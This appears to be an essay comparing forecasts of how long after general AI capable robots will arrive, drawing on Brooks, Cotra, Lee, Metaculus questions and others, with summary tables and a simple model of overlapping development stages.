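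Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, expects the dexterity of robots in real use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he says it could still improve a great deal. He has published dated predictions since 2018 and reviews them every January. He predicts that dexterous robot hands will be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hopes they will be by 2040. He does not expect a robot that can get around almost any American home, including the steps, to be on sale before 2030 or affordable before 2035. The 2030 and 2035 dates are the earliest he considers likely, so his central guesses are later.

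Cotra and Lee debated a much stricter milestone, an AI population that could maintain and expand itself with no human labor. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree partly about how easily AI could acquire knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on those jobs by then because automating them is profitable, or that AI will be good enough at experimenting to work out what it doesn't know.

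Denain and Rivière released a series of questions with Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions. In early December 2026, a page of current estimates from exmateriae, the forecaster who posted the series, showed that the 16 people who answered expected general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032. In June, the 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* gave a median of August 2030. For an older question about a reliable household robot (Metaculus, 2024), the median in October 2025 was August 2032, with a range from 2029 to 2038, which is fairly close to Brooks's dates.

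These are small groups, and their opinions can change quickly. Between October 2025 and July 2026, Metaculus forecasters went from a 45% to a 74% chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video will cost under $20,000 before 2030.

### Sorting by milestone

The table puts the forecasts in order of milestone, from software to a fully automated economy. "Today" means the date of the forecast.

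| Forecast | Clock starts | Milestone | Time | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang, 2024 | AGI without a body | AGI that controls robots | About zero | Shared engineering problems |
| Gao, September 2026 (AsiaOne) | Today | Robots attempt spoken tasks | Under 1 year | Fast progress in robot software |
| Autofac Era, 2025 | Mental labor automated | AI can automate physical labor | 1–2 years, perhaps none | Manufacturing, worker resistance |
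| Brooks, January 2026 | Today | Robots in use approach human dexterity | Over 10 years | Unsuitable data and training |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Superintelligence | Robots run factories | "Soon" | Robotics is mostly software |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Superintelligence | A million robots a month | About 6 months | AI design, converted car plants |
| Amodei, February 2026 | "Country of geniuses" | Trillions of dollars in revenue | 1–2 years more than other AI | Diffusion |
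| Sevilla and Edelman, 2025 | Cognitive work automated | Hundreds of millions of robots | 3 years | Investment and production |
| Binder, 2026 | Machines can replace every worker | Hundreds of millions of robots | Up to 8 years | Building the supply chain |
| Lee, 2026 | Prototype with human abilities | 100 million to 1 billion robots | 10–20 years | Cost, durability, repairs |
| Cotra, 2026 | Today | AI needs no human labor | Probably under 10 years | Software and industry automated in parallel |
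| Lee, 2026 | Today | AI needs no human labor | 50 years (median) | Bodies, repairs, unwritten knowledge |

Several of these forecasters disagree less than they seem to. Jang expects no lag and Binder expects one of up to eight years, but Binder's eight years are for building the robots. He agrees that an AI able to do remote work could learn to operate them well. Gao and Brooks also seem to disagree, but Gao is talking about simple jobs in factories and shops, and Brooks expects specialized grippers to open up enormous markets. Both could be right if, by 2030, robots work on many production lines but none can find a key in a coat pocket by touch.

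In AI 2027, production reaches 12 million robots a year in about six months. That is more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids after three years, though AI 2027 has a superintelligence in charge instead of ordinary managers. Lee, Binder, and Sevilla and Edelman all forecast fleets of roughly the same size, but the time they expect this to take differs by a factor of three to seven.

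### What they still disagree about

Jang's forecast depends on motor skill arriving together with general intelligence. Brooks doubts this, drawing on a distinction he has used since 1991. A *situated* machine responds to the here and now of the world, while an *embodied* one also has a body and senses the immediate effects of what that body does. Brooks thinks today's training methods ignore inertia and force, and so turn robots into "just apps with legs and arms". Those methods are good enough for a suction gripper, because once the software has chosen where to put the cup, the suction and soft plastic hold the object. But a robot helping a frail person out of bed must keep adjusting its force, because the person may lean on it or slip.

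GPT-6 Astra's results fit this distinction fairly well, since it beat trained controllers on open-ended tasks but lost to the best one on precise tasks. Even the best controller failed most of the precise tasks, so the results don't show whether more training of the same kind would be enough.

Forecasters also disagree about whether robots need new hardware. Lee suggests that a body like ours might require a different kind of technology. Airplanes outperform birds in many ways, but nobody can build a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and lands on a branch, and steel fingers don't heal after a cut. Cotra asks whether someone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, and mass production should lower it. If not, the lag also includes the unknown time needed to invent the technology. Cotra adds that very capable AI might skip conventional robots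 and develop small machines based on biology. Forethought puts nanotechnology at a later stage of industrial growth, after robot factories.

Forecasters also differ on how much the work on robots will overlap with the development of AI. Lee measures the lag from when a working prototype exists. Cotra expects companies to automate mines, power plants and chip factories while AI is still improving. Sevilla and Edelman think much depends on how early investors become convinced that capable AI is coming, because robots ordered in advance would be ready when the AI arrived.

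### A model with four stages

A simple model shows how much the overlap matters. Let *c* be the time needed to learn skilled control, *d* the time to design capable bodies, *p* the time to produce enough robots, and *a* the time for employers and households to adopt them. If each stage starts only when the one before it has finished, the lag is

*S* = *c* + *d* + *p* + *a*.

If all four start together and don't hold each other up, the lag is only as long as the longest stage, *M*. For anything in between,

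*L* = *M* + (1 − *v*)(*S* − *M*),

where *v* is the degree of overlap, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

The next table applies this to the milestone of robots doing most physical work. The inputs are illustrations, not estimates. Five years of production is Todd's hopeful figure for converting the car industry, and 15 years is the middle of Lee's range. The short case assumes that engineers can build good enough bodies from existing parts, while the long case includes several years of research on touch sensors and artificial muscles.

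| Years | Short-lag case | Long-lag case |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.5 | 3 |
| Body design | 1 | 7 |
| Production | 5 | 15 |
| Adoption | 2 | 10 |
| **Lag with no overlap** | 8.5 | 35 |
| **Lag with half overlap** | 6.75 | 25 |
| **Lag with complete overlap** | 5 | 15 |

Overlap between stages takes 3.5 years off the short case and 20 off the long one, so it matters most to people who expect every stage to be slow. If the stages overlap completely, the total is the same whether control takes six months or three years, because production takes longer anyway. The dispute over motor skill then affects forecasts of when robots become skillful, but not of when they do most of the work.

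The stages can't overlap completely, because a factory has to build a robot before anyone can use it, and few investors would pay for a million robots whose hands didn't work. But suppliers can build gear and motor factories while engineers are still improving the hands, and a company can update the software of robots it has already sold. The model also treats the economy as one block, but a warehouse could go through all four stages before a plumber had a robot worth buying.

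### Why the arrival date changes the lag

The stages can also begin before general AI exists. Companies are already training controllers, designing hands and building factories, and any work they finish before general AI arrives does not add to the lag.

Suppose that robotics, at its present pace and without general AI, would need *R* more years to reach some milestone. General AI arrives after *T* years and makes the remaining work *k* times faster. The lag is then

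*L* = (*R* − *T*) / *k*,

or zero if *T* is greater than *R*. The table uses *R* = 20 and *k* = 3, which are again only illustrations.

| General AI arrives in | Lag | Robots reach the milestone in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.3 years | 7.3 years |
| 5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 10 years | 3.3 years | 13.3 years |
| 15 years | 1.7 years | 16.7 years |
| 20 years | None | 20 years |

If general AI arrives later, the lag is shorter, but the robots still arrive later. With these inputs, the lag is one to two years only if general AI is 14 to 17 years away.

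Binder makes a similar point without the formula. If AGI arrived tomorrow, there would be far too few robot bodies, arms and sensors to use it. If it arrived in 2036, there might already be millions of robots at work and a much larger industry making them. Going from 54,000 humanoids a year to 10 million takes about seven and a half doublings. If output doubled every nine months for the next five years, all but one of those doublings would be over before a general AI arrived at the end of 2031. Money may well come early, since the forecasters on exmateriae's page gave an 80% chance that a company or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031.

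The formula leaves out why general AI might arrive late. If it is late because current learning methods stall, robot controllers will probably stall too, since they depend on the same methods. Companies might still improve motors, gears and batteries, but they would have less reason to build millions of robots, so the lag would shrink by less than the table suggests. An early arrival could also bring a larger speed-up if it led quickly to superintelligence, as it does in AI 2027.

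The definition of AGI can also push back its forecast date. Longterm Wiki reproduces a Metaculus question that doesn't count a system as AGI until it has general robotic capabilities.

Subtracting the forecast date for general AI from the one for robots can mislead, because the lag depends on when general AI arrives. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, general AI arrives in 2028 and robots reach the milestone in 2036. In the other, both happen in 2038. The average dates, 2033 and 2037, are four years apart, but the actual lag is either eight years or zero.

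Forecasters' past errors bear on which of those futures is more likely. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were only a little too optimistic. Brooks's experience with robots was the reverse, since people thought him a pessimist in 2018, but after eight years he judges that he was slightly too optimistic overall. For example, he had hoped to see a laboratory robot carry a package from a van to inside a front door by now, and knew of none in January 2026. If both patterns continue, general AI will come sooner than most people expect and robots later, so the lag will be longer than either forecast implies. However, robots completed nearly all of Holson's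 challenges more than a year ahead of his schedule, so the pattern for robots may not continue.
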